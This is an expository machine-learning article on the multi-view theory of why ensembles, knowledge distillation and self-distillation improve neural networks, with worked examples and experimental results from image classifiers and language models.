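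The features can differ in strength, but the measured disagreement between networks limits how unequal they can be. If one feature of each class wins with probability $p$, two networks disagree on a share $2p(1-p)\mu$ of the images, while each has an error of $\mu/2$. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found ratios of error to disagreement between 1 and 1.3, which correspond to $p$ between 50% and 74%. In the earlier example, a 10% advantage in strength gave a $p$ of about 79%, which would make the networks agree more than real ones do. Real data may contain features that are very closely matched in strength, or many more than two features per class.

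The theory does not include label noise, which is an obvious rival explanation because networks that memorise different wrong labels would also disagree. Allen-Zhu and Li argue against this explanation because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have almost no label noise. They also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data, with and without 10% wrong labels. Accuracy varied by 0.5 to 1 percentage points between seeds, but averaging the networks' outputs did not improve it. Random variation between networks is therefore not enough to produce the complementary errors seen on photographs.

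### Do different networks converge?

However, Simon and colleagues review a large body of work suggesting that networks with different seeds, widths and architectures learn similar representations. Some of this similarity extends to individual neurons, and some to networks trained on different tasks or kinds of data, such as images and text. The similarity tends to grow as models become larger and more accurate. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures turned the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

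Simon and colleagues caution that the full extent of this convergence is unknown. They cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

The four-feature example shows how two networks can look alike and still make different errors. Suppose one network detects $v_1$ and another detects $v_2$. Ignoring the faint traces, each feature appears in 90% of class 1 and never in class 2. If the classes are equally common, each detector is active on 45% of all images, and both are active on 40%. The correlation between them is

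$$\frac{0.40-0.45^2}{0.45\,(1-0.45)}\approx0.80.$$

A method that compares responses across many images would rate the two detectors as very similar, because they differ only on the single-view images of class 1, which are a tenth of the total. The two networks make different errors on those images. The same problem affects the interaction tensor, which may merge wheels and headlights into a single feature if the correlation threshold is low enough. A high average similarity between two networks therefore does not show that they have learned the same features.

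## Why can several averaged networks beat one larger network?

Two networks that rely on different features fail on different images, so averaging their outputs can correct mistakes that each makes alone. A larger network can represent all the same features, but gradient descent may stop before the network has learned them all.

### The union of the learned features

In the multi-view model, a single network has a test error of about $\mu/2$, where $\mu$ is the share of images that strongly show only one of their class's two features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove in Theorem 2 that, with probability close to 1, the average of several such networks that differ only in their random initial weights classifies every training image correctly and has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$. (The paper's introduction gives the looser bound $0.01\mu$.) The number of networks required grows very slowly with the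 number of classes, as a power of its logarithm.

A rough calculation shows why a few networks are enough. Suppose each network learns one of a class's two features, with equal probability and independently of the other networks. The chance that all $K$ networks miss a particular feature is $2^{-K}$. If a single network that has learned the feature can make the average correct, the ensemble fails only on single-view images whose one strong feature every network missed. Its test error is then

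$$2^{-K}\mu,$$

which is $\mu/2$ for one network, $\mu/4$ for two and just under $0.001\mu$ for ten. The features need not be evenly matched. If one wins 74% of the time, which is about as uneven as the measured disagreement between real networks allows, ten networks still reduce the error to about $0.025\mu$.

The calculation assumes that a minority of networks can determine the averaged prediction. In the earlier four-feature example, an image from class 1 that contains only $v_2$ gets a score of 1 from networks that have learned $v_2$ and 0 from the rest. If three networks out of ten have learned it, the average is 0.3, which still exceeds the other class's score of at most 0.1. If the image contained a stronger trace of the other class, that class could score higher. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that features of other classes are very weak in single-view images.

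Real ensembles improve accuracy much less than the theorem predicts. Averaging ten copies of ResNet-28-2, a small image classifier, reduced the test error on CIFAR-100 from 23.6% to 18.9%, which removed only a fifth of the errors. Most errors on real photographs must therefore have causes that the two-feature model leaves out, such as features that none of the ten networks learned.

### Training the networks together

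If the benefit came only from having more weights, it should not matter whether the ten networks train separately or together. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in 2020 by adding up the outputs of several networks and training the sum as one model. They made the same comparison for linearised networks, which can only recombine the features they have at the start. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-100:

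| Model | One model | Ten averaged | Trained jointly as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% (ten networks) |
| ResNet-28-10, five times as wide | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% (four networks) |
| Linearised ResNet10-4 | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% (ten networks) |

For the linearised model, joint training works better than averaging separately trained networks. Each network contributes its own random features, and joint training can find the best coefficients for all of them at once. The average of ten separate fits is one of the many combinations that joint training could produce.

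The sum of ten ordinary networks could also compute the average, so it has enough capacity to match the ensemble, but gradient descent finds a different solution. When the networks train together, their outputs are added to make one prediction. Once one network detects $v_1$ strongly enough to classify an image, the gradient shrinks for all ten, leaving little for learning $v_2$. If they train separately, each network's gradient depends only on its own prediction, so some of them learn $v_2$.

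In the two-layer theory, the sum of ten networks is a network with ten times as many hidden units. The theorem for single networks covers a wide range of widths, so within that range the sum, if trained jointly, still learns one feature for almost every class. Joint and separate training differ in this way only if the features can change, so the reversal in the table points to feature learning.

The theory predicts that the sum will do about as well as one network, but the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks did three points worse. Lazy training may be the reason, because adding networks without dividing by their number increases the scale of the output, so each network has to change less. For ten networks, the criterion $\kappa$ from the theory of lazy training falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. This explanation is a conjecture, since that theory derives $\kappa$ for the squared loss and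 these networks used cross-entropy.

There are also better ways to build a larger network than summing narrow ones. The number of weights in a ResNet grows roughly with the square of its width, so one ResNet-28-10 has about 2.5 times as many weights as ten ResNet-28-2 networks together. It reached 81.5% accuracy, slightly above the narrow ensemble's 81.1%. The CIFAR-100 results therefore show that separate training finds features that joint training misses, but not that an ensemble beats every larger network.

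### With fixed features, one large model wins

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about ridge regression on random features, where the models cannot learn features of their own. In this setting, a total of $M$ features is divided equally among $K$ models, which are trained on the same data, and their predictions are averaged. If the ridge penalty is tuned for each value of $K$, the expected test error is lowest for $K=1$ and rises with every further split.

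The proof uses the decomposition

$$E_K=\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{K}.$$

The variance measures how much a prediction changes with the random draw of features. The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all draws, including any noise in the labels. Averaging $K$ models divides the variance by $K$. Giving one model $K$ times as many features reduces the variance faster if the penalty is adjusted to keep the bias constant. So no ensemble of these models, however large, can beat a single model with infinitely many features.

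Ruben and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total. Splitting did little harm when each model still had many more features than training examples, because the error then depends almost entirely on the total number of features. Ensembles also stayed close to their best error over a wider range of penalties, which is useful when careful tuning isn't possible. The theorem concerns squared error and relies on the standard approximation of random features as Gaussian projections.

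An ensemble of real networks that beats a larger network must therefore differ from this model in some way. Ruben and colleagues suggest that the larger network may be overfitting because its regularisation is poorly tuned, or that the networks may be learning features. They also cite Abe and colleagues (2022) and Vyas and colleagues (2023), who questioned whether deep ensembles are worth using when a single network of similar total size is available.

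### Is the gain just reduced variance?

An older explanation of ensembles doesn't mention features. It holds that each network's predictions contain random errors and that averaging cancels some of them. For the squared error this is an exact identity. If $\bar f$ is the average of the predictions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and $y$ is the right answer, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_k(f_k-\bar f)^2.$$

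Suppose two networks predict 0.9 and 0.5 and the right answer is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The averaged prediction is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two predictions. Whenever the members' predictions differ, the ensemble's squared error is therefore lower than their average squared error. With cross-entropy loss, the ensemble's loss is also never higher than the average of its members' losses.

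There is no such guarantee for accuracy. If three networks in a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1, two of them classify the image correctly, but the average is 0.37, so the ensemble misclassifies it. Allen-Zhu and Li give a more extreme example, in which averaging networks with random outputs lowers the loss while the predictions remain random.

In their experiments on Gaussian data, averaging again reduced the variation between networks, but accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly. For labels from a two-layer network, for example, a single network reached 67.7% and the ensemble 65.1%. The multi-view theory predicts no gain here because Gaussian inputs contain no redundant features. But the lack of gain is also compatible with the variance account if the networks share most of their errors, since averaging cannot remove shared errors.

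Another of their arguments against the variance account is weaker. They observe that networks with different seeds vary by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-100, too little to explain a gain of up to five points. But these figures measure variation in overall accuracy, whereas the variance account concerns variation in predictions on individual images.

The multi-view theory describes one source of variance. For an image that contains only $v_2$, a network's score for the correct class is 1 or 0, depending on the seed. This score has a variance of 0.25, which falls to 0.025 when ten networks are averaged. The theory also explains where this variance comes from and why a larger network may not remove it. Adding features to a random-feature model makes its prediction less dependent on the random draw, but a wider network in the multi-view model still learns only one of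 $v_1$ and $v_2$, and which one it learns is as random as before.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much of this variation comes from the seed and how much from the choice of training examples. They gave the training examples random weights and trained a group of networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset, for several classification tasks. The seeds accounted for most of the variation, in line with the disagreement that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues measured.

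### Language models with limited text

The strongest evidence that an ensemble can beat a larger network comes from language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train a model when computation is plentiful but text is scarce. They cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which is very little by current standards.

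The usual approach soon failed. Repeating the text too often made the loss on new text rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues therefore tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes through the data separately for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the standard value. With this tuning, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed the curve

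$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The limit of 3.43 estimates the loss of an infinitely large single model trained on this text.

They then trained several models with 300 million weights each, changing only the seeds, and averaged their logits. The ensemble's loss also approached a limit as the number of models grew:

| Approach, 200 million tokens | Loss on new text |
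|---|---|
| Best single model with standard weight decay | 3.75 |
| Single model with tuned settings, limit of infinite size | 3.43 |
| 300-million-weight models, limit of infinitely many | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Limit of infinitely many models of infinite size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss by 0.09 means the model gives the actual next token about 9% more probability on average. Three models were enough to beat the estimated limit for single models. Four models, with 1.2 billion weights in total, reached a loss of 3.37, whereas the fitted curve gives about 3.47 for a single model with 1.4 billion weights.

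Large ensembles did best when their members passed through the data more often and used less weight decay than was best for a single model, even though this made each member overfit more. The bias–variance formula suggests why. A single model's error includes all of its variance, so it needs strong regularisation. Averaging many models cancels most of the variance, so the members can use weaker regularisation, which can reduce the bias. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted members may also learn more varied features.

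The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of 3.17. An ensemble that was actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard approach with 3.75 times as much text. Curves fitted to repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that this saving in data stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows.

The gains also carried over to three standard question-answering benchmarks, where the best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model without the stronger regularisation. Kim and colleagues also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This comparison overstates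 how much data ensembling saves by itself, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Better settings alone had raised the single-model result with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

A single model can also achieve most of an ensemble's gain. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models, which together had a loss of 3.32, to generate new text. They then trained a new model with 300 million weights on both the original and the generated text. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. The ordinary model had enough weights to reach the lower loss, but ordinary training on the original text did not get it there.

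Self-distillation also worked. A single 300-million-weight model generated text to train a new model with the same architecture, and this student roughly matched the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large single model. Mixing in the original text avoided the degradation that earlier studies had warned can result from training on generated text.

Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view theory to explain their results, but they didn't examine which features their models learned. The ensemble's excess loss shrank roughly like $1/K$, as the variance formula predicts. On the other hand, ensembles of random-feature models cannot beat the infinitely large model, and these ensembles apparently did. Poor regularisation probably isn't the reason, because the single models had carefully tuned weight decay. By Ruben and colleagues' argument, that leaves feature learning as the candidate explanation.

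The comparison relies on extrapolating from four model sizes, although repeating the fit with three seeds changed the estimated limits by at most 0.02. The largest model was also unusually shallow for its width, with 16 layers where the next smaller one had 24, which could have made the limit for single models look worse than it is. By the same kind of estimate, even infinitely many models with 150 million weights would do worse than the best single model, because averaging cannot capture patterns that none of them can learn.

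### New tasks and shifted data

Ensembles may have a larger advantage when the data change, because a feature that hardly matters for the original task can become important for a new one. Yunis describes a 2023 study in which Zhang and Bottou compared a large network with an ensemble of smaller ones that had the same total number of weights. The two performed about equally well on the training distribution, but the ensemble's features were substantially better when the researchers fitted linear probes for a related task.

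Yunis found the same in 2026 with the ImageNet networks and CIFAR-100 probes described earlier. The ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seeds together reached 29.8%, while one network four times as wide reached 25.1%, even though it had 181 million weights and the ten had about 110 million in total. The ensemble had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its features, because it gave the probe 5,120 activations (512 from the last hidden layer of each network), while the wide network gave it 2,048. But ten identical networks would give the probe no more information than one, so the ten must have learned partly different features.

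Yunis also compared an ensemble of six small language models with one model three times as wide. All were trained on children's stories, then tested on new stories and on Simple English Wikipedia. The wide model was slightly better on the stories, and the ensemble was better on Wikipedia. This is weak evidence, because none of the models had learned much that applied to Wikipedia. Even the ensemble's loss there was 7.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the correct next token.

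Yunis's similarity penalty, which deliberately increases the variety among networks, improved results for images, but attempts to increase variety did not clearly help language models. For these, Yunis tried several versions of the same penalty, rewarded networks for making different predictions, and gave extra weight to tokens that earlier networks had predicted wrongly or with little confidence. The losses ranged from 7.65 to 7.72, compared with 7.68 for networks that differed only in their seeds.

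The similarity penalty made the language models' activations different, but the gradients of their prediction losses remained similar. Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. Rewarding different predictions has another drawback, because it can also reward wrong ones. Different random seeds don't guarantee useful variety either. In Shah and colleagues' ensembles, every member relied on the same noisy feature.

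### When the members agree too much

Averaging helps little with some kinds of network because the networks being averaged make nearly the same predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested graph neural networks, which process graphs such as molecules or road networks. Each layer updates a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours.

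Vieira and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight data sets. In image classification, ensembles typically gave the correct label about 20% more probability than a single network. On the graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1%. For one of them, sorting scientific papers by subject, accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.1%. When the networks predicted numbers instead of classes, the gain was typically about 5%. Ensembles of ten gave much the same results, and so did tests on shifted data.

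The averaged networks ended up making very similar predictions despite their different starting weights. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the way graph networks mix each node with its neighbours, which smooths out differences. They also used the graph's structure to derive an upper limit on how much the networks could disagree. The largest gain, about 14%, came from a data set in which connected nodes tend to differ, which fits this explanation, although the estimate was very uncertain. The small gains came mainly from averaging out random training errors, which made predictions slightly more accurate.

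Averaging has a different limitation in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, trained several such models with different seeds and averaged their outputs at every step. Because the training loss is a squared error, averaging should reduce it, and it did so consistently but only slightly. Image quality, measured by how closely the images' statistics matched those of real photographs, did not reliably improve. On photographs of faces, the ensemble did better than its average member but not its best one.

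Combining the networks with a median or other rules instead of an average did not clearly improve image quality either. Part of the reason may again be that the networks were similar, since Razafindralambo and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models with different initial weights converged to similar functions. They also investigated a mismatch between training loss and image quality. A lower loss does not guarantee better images, just as it does not guarantee higher accuracy in classification.

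## What does a distilled student learn that labels alone do not teach?

On CIFAR-100, the image classifier ResNet-28-2 reaches a test accuracy of 76.4% when it trains on the labels. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the same network on the same photographs to match the averaged outputs of ten such networks, and it reached 79.0%. Kim and colleagues distilled a language model from an ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. The students had no more weights than the individual networks in the ensembles, so lack of capacity cannot explain why ordinary training misses the better solution. Failure to learn the labels cannot explain the ResNet's lower accuracy either, because it classified almost all of its training photographs correctly. Either the ensemble's outputs contain information that the labels lack, or they make the same information easier to learn.

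### A trace of another class

In the earlier four-feature example, $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. An image of class 1 might have $v_1$ and $v_2$ at strength 1 and $v_3$ at strength 0.1, for example if it shows a car whose headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. Each network in the ensemble has learned one feature per class, so they all give class 1 a score of 1. The half that have learned $v_3$ give class 2 a score of 0.1, and the others give it 0. The average scores are 1 and 0.05, which Allen-Zhu and Li double and write as (2, 0.1). On the same scale, a student that has learned $v_4$ but not $v_3$ outputs (2, 0).

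Both outputs classify the image correctly, but only the first reveals the trace of $v_3$. Gradient descent changes the student's score for class 2 in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability. The hard label's target for class 2 is 0, and the ensemble's is 0.130:

| Trace in the image of class 1 | Student's probability for class 2 | Push from the hard label | Push from the soft label |
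|---|---|---|---|
| $v_3$, not learned | 0.119 | −0.119 | +0.011 |
| $v_4$, learned | 0.142 | −0.142 | −0.012 |

The hard label lowers the score for class 2 on every image of class 1. The soft label raises that score on the images that contain $v_3$ and lowers it on those that contain $v_4$. Because $v_1$ and $v_2$ occur in both kinds of image, their effects roughly cancel over many images, and the remaining change turns the hidden units for class 2 towards $v_3$. Once the student responds equally to $v_3$ and $v_4$, its outputs match the ensemble's.

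These images are also much more common than those from which a network could learn $v_3$ through hard labels. If the two traces are equally frequent, a quarter of all images belong to class 1 and contain a trace of $v_3$, while only a twentieth belong to class 2 and show $v_3$ without $v_4$. In the general model with many classes, the ratio of the first kind of image to the second is at least about $2/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of single-view images. With $\mu=0.01$, a feature appears weakly in images of other classes at least about 200 times as often as it appears alone in an image of its own class.

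A suitable temperature keeps such small differences visible. If all the logits were five times as large, the ensemble's and the student's probabilities for class 2 would differ by only 0.00003 at $T=1$. Raising the temperature to $T=5$ would restore the difference to 0.011.

### The distillation theorem

Theorem 3 of Allen-Zhu and Li proves that this works in the multi-view model. The student $F$ starts from new random weights and trains on the same images as the networks in the ensemble $G$. At each step, its weights change by

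$$-\eta\,\nabla L(F)\;-\;\eta'\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\{0,\;p_i^{\tau}(F,X)-p_i^{\tau}(G,X)\}\,\nabla F_i(X)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary training on the hard labels. In the second, $p_i^{\tau}$ is the probability of class $i$, calculated from scores that are capped and rescaled, as with a temperature. This term acts only when the student gives a class less probability than the ensemble does, so it can only raise scores. Its learning rate $\eta'$ is larger than $\eta$ by a power of the number of classes.

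With probability close to 1, the student then classifies every training image correctly, with a test error of at most $0.001\mu$, during at least 90% of the training steps. A network trained only on the hard labels has a test error of at least $0.49\mu$. The student must therefore have learned both features of nearly every class.

The theorem relies on the assumptions of the multi-view model and on images that contain weak features of other classes. If no car looked a little like a cat, the ensemble's output on cars would give a student no information about the cat features it had missed.

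### Real students and linearised ones

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the distillation ten times for each of six networks, changing only the random seed, then averaged each network's ten students. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100. The final number in a network's name is its width factor, except in ResNet-34, which has a width factor of 1.

| Network | One network, hard labels | Ten of them averaged | One student | Ten students averaged |
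|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 75.60% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.43% | 81.56% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.51% | 83.36% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.54% | 84.27% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 84.87% |

Every distilled student beat its counterpart trained on hard labels. The three wide students kept 70 to 79% of the ensemble's gain, but the three narrow ones kept only 37 to 54%. Capacity therefore seems to limit how much of the gain a student can keep, though it doesn't explain why students trained on hard labels do worse.

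Distillation failed for models that cannot learn features. On CIFAR-100, a student distilled from an ensemble of linearised ResNets reached only 31.4%, slightly below the best single model's 31.9%. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li tried nine models with fixed random features. Averaging improved accuracy by 3 to 6.4 points over the best single model, while the students ranged from 4 points below that model to 0.6 above it. Comparing one student with the best of ten models slightly disadvantages distillation, but too little to hide a gain of several points. The result makes sense if the ensemble's advantage comes from the other networks' features, which a student with fixed features cannot learn.

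### Do students learn the ensemble's features?

If every student had learned all the features, as in the theorem, averaging students would gain nothing. In the table it gains 0.7 to 2.1 points, compared with 3.2 to 5.2 for networks trained on hard labels. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the students learned most of the ensemble's features. The smaller gains show that students make more similar errors, but this is partly because they all train to match the same outputs. Two students could agree because both learned every feature or because both missed the same ones. The students' higher accuracy favours the first explanation but does not prove it. The remaining gains, largest for narrow networks, show that the students still differ.

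In a June 2026 study, Kang and Kim examined the features more directly. They trained 20 small ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-100 labels, another 20 as students, and 20 much deeper ResNet-152 networks as teachers, then built one interaction tensor for all 60. An average image had about 71 active features for the networks trained on labels, 60 for the students and 59 for the teachers. The students and teachers also had far fewer features that occur in only a few images. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation prunes such features and leaves a compact set that the student uses on many images.

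This appears to contradict the multi-view theory, in which students learn more features than ordinary networks. However, the teachers in this study were single networks, which cannot pass on the combined features of an ensemble. The definitions of a feature also differ, because the interaction tensor includes activation patterns that may be unrelated to the label.

Kang and Kim's figures count the features that at least one of the 20 networks uses on an image. No single network could have 71 features, because they describe each one by exactly 50 components. A group of students can therefore have a lower count because its members resemble each other, even if no individual student uses fewer features. This would agree with the smaller gain from averaging students. Because the number of components is fixed, the method also cannot detect whether a student has learned more features than a network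 trained on labels.

Students shared 170 features with their teachers, while networks with the same architecture as the students but trained on labels alone shared 96. Soft labels evidently moved the students' features towards the teachers'.

Training a student to copy its teacher's internal activations is less successful than training it to match the teacher's outputs. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) used a ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100 and students with at most a tenth as many parameters. Matching the teacher's outputs improved every student they tested. They then added FitNets, which also trains the student to reproduce the activations of one of the teacher's middle layers. This lowered accuracy in all 15 paired runs, by an average of 1.2 percentage points for small ResNets and 0.4 for MobileNetV2.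 The drop depended on how heavily the extra loss term was weighted, and it almost vanished at a tenth of the usual weight in the one student tested. A student can benefit from its teacher's outputs without reproducing the activations behind them.

Matching a teacher's outputs also cannot teach a student a feature that the teacher lacks. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) solved a model in which the right answer depends on a hidden factor missing from the teacher. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the student's error on the task but does not change its training or its error relative to the teacher. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the factor never affects the student's targets, but it means that a low distillation loss is poor evidence of good performance on the task. Training partly on the true labels, as Hinton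 and colleagues recommended, gives the student another way to learn such a feature.

### Faster to the same result?

On a rival account, distillation helps a student learn faster but does not change what it eventually learns. The main evidence comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students trained only on soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every possible next token, and not on hard labels, which give the token that actually comes next in the text.

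For ordinary training, the loss of a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of text followed the curve

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid and the other letters are fitted constants. As $D$ grows, the second fraction vanishes and the loss approaches a limit that depends only on the model's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation could not beat ordinary training when both had enough text or computation. With unlimited text, a student reached the same limit only if it had the best possible teacher for its size.

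Distillation did better than ordinary training when a teacher already existed and the student had limited training text. Ordinary training gave the lower loss when the computation budget also had to cover training the teacher. As teachers improved, students matched their teachers' outputs less closely, and beyond some point the students' loss rose.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, explain how distillation could speed up learning without changing the result. In their first model, the teacher sees all the inputs $x$ and the student sees only some of them, $v$. Both are generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. When the teacher has been fitted to $n$ examples, its predictions $\hat y_i$ satisfy

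$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)\,x_i=0.$$

The student's inputs $v_i$ are part of $x_i$, so the same sum with $v_i$ in place of $x_i$ is also zero. Replacing the true label $y_i$ with $\hat y_i$ therefore doesn't change the student's average gradient, whatever its weights, and training on either one ends at the same solution.

The difference is in the noise of individual SGD steps. Suppose "sunny" follows a certain phrase 30% of the time. Hard labels are then 1 or 0 with a variance of 0.21, and estimating the probability to within about 0.01 takes some 2,100 examples. A perfect teacher gives the answer 0.3 every time. For a word that follows 99.9% of the time, the variance is only 0.001 and about 10 examples are enough. With a perfect teacher, distillation lowers the noise in the gradient by

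$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\,vv^{\top}\big],$$

which is zero if the inputs determine the label completely.

In the second model, the target is a matrix with several components, and the student can represent only the strongest. The teacher represents only the few strongest. Suppose the strongest component has strength 4 and one that the teacher leaves out has strength 2. Near the end of training, any part of this weaker component in the student's weights fades at rate $4-2=2$ if the student trains on the original matrix and at rate 4 if it trains on the teacher's. Both students converge to the same result, but Xie and colleagues proved that the distilled one can converge sooner if the matrix is large enough relative to the required precision. Distillation doesn't speed up the fading of components that the teacher keeps, so one of strength 3 would still fade at rate 1.

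They also tested the prediction about noisy labels on GPT-2, an early language model. They sorted text by how uncertain a model was about the next token, then distilled the medium-sized GPT-2 into the small one. With distillation, the small model needed fewer steps than with ordinary training to reach the same loss on every part of the text, and the difference was largest where the next token was most uncertain.

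These models match the result for linearised networks, where distillation did not improve final accuracy. But the models have fixed features, and the first has only one best solution. A network that learns its features can fit the same labels in many ways, so hard and soft labels may lead it to different solutions.

### Learning from an unfinished teacher

Distillation can also speed up learning by pointing the student to features in a useful order. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained students on a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training. In their main task, a parity problem, each example has 100 inputs of $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on the product of six of them. No single input is correlated with this product, so the network has to find all six at once.

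The teacher, with 50,000 hidden units, stayed near chance for about 10 million steps and then learned the task abruptly. During this jump, its outputs were temporarily correlated with each of the six relevant inputs individually. A student could use these correlations to find the inputs one by one, then learn to multiply them. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students with 100 hidden units on the outputs of one intermediate checkpoint, then on those of the finished teacher. The students reached 100% accuracy with a checkpoint from the middle of the jump, but not with one from its beginning or end.

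They proved a similar advantage for two-layer networks. For a parity of $k$ out of $d$ inputs and a fixed target error, the number of examples needed to train with one well-chosen teacher checkpoint grows like $2^k d^2$. Training on the labels or distilling from a nearly perfect final teacher takes at least about $d^{k-1}$ examples. With $d=100$ and $k=6$, these expressions are 640,000 and 10 billion, ignoring constants.

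The extra information comes from the mistakes of a teacher that has not finished training. A perfect teacher adds nothing, because its outputs are the correct labels. The softness of the labels cannot explain the effect, because Panigrahi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.0001, which makes the teacher's outputs almost identical to hard labels. Noise reduction cannot explain it either, since a parity has no label noise.

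They found a comparable pattern in small language models that fill in missing words. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the best intermediate checkpoint was from when the teacher relied most on neighbouring words. Students that learned from a series of checkpoints went on to make better use of distant words, and a linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately from these students' outputs. Using checkpoints also improved accuracy on text from Wikipedia and books.

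### Which predictions separate the accounts

If distillation only saves time, a network trained on hard labels should eventually catch up with a distilled one. The multi-view theory predicts that it won't on a fixed set of images, because little gradient remains once the network has fitted them. The CIFAR-100 results favour the multi-view theory, but training lasted only 140 passes through the data, so they don't rule out catching up later. When Kim and colleagues trained ordinary models on limited text, longer training eventually made them worse.

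The findings of Busbridge and colleagues are consistent with this, because their comparison let the amount of text grow. With an endless supply of new images, a network in the multi-view model would keep getting some single-view examples wrong, and training on these could eventually teach it the missing features. Both accounts therefore predict that training on hard labels catches up with distillation when data are unlimited.

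Noise reduction predicts that the benefit of distillation disappears as label noise falls to zero, whereas the multi-view theory predicts a benefit even without label noise. The CIFAR-100 results fit the multi-view theory, since the dataset has almost no label noise and students still gained about two points or more. The GPT-2 experiment fits the noise account, since the next word in a text is often uncertain. Both mechanisms may operate, with noise reduction mattering more for language, and learning features the student would otherwise miss mattering more for photographs.

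A cleaner test would compare two teachers with the same loss, an ensemble and a single large network. According to the scaling law, a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The multi-view theory implies that the ensemble could be the better teacher, because its outputs reflect features that the large network may have missed. Busbridge and colleagues used only single networks as teachers, so their experiments don't test this. It would also help to know which images a student gets right only with distillation. The theory predicts that these are mostly images on which the networks in the ensemble disagreed, but Allen-Zhu and Li report only overall accuracy.

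Neither account explains all the information in soft labels. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised data that included random labels. Students trained on the teachers' soft labels for only some of the examples still learned something about the memorised labels of the rest. Random labels follow no pattern that a useful feature could capture, and hard labels for some examples carry no information about the others, however long a student trains on them.

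## How can a student outperform its teacher?

A student distilled from an ensemble has a teacher that is more accurate than any ordinary network of the student's size. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and trained on the same images, yet the student still tends to outperform it. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-28-2 trained on the labels, and 78.1% with a student trained to match one such network. Self-distillation improved their other five networks by between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points.

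### Adding the teacher's features

In the multi-view model, every class has two sufficient features, and a network usually learns only one of them. In Theorem 4 of Allen-Zhu and Li, two networks, $F$ and $G$, start from different random weights and train on the labels. $F$ then continues training with $G$ as its teacher, using only $G$'s outputs. As when the teacher is an ensemble, the faint traces of a class's features in images of other classes let $F$ learn features that only $G$ has learned. $F$ also keeps the features it learned from the labels.

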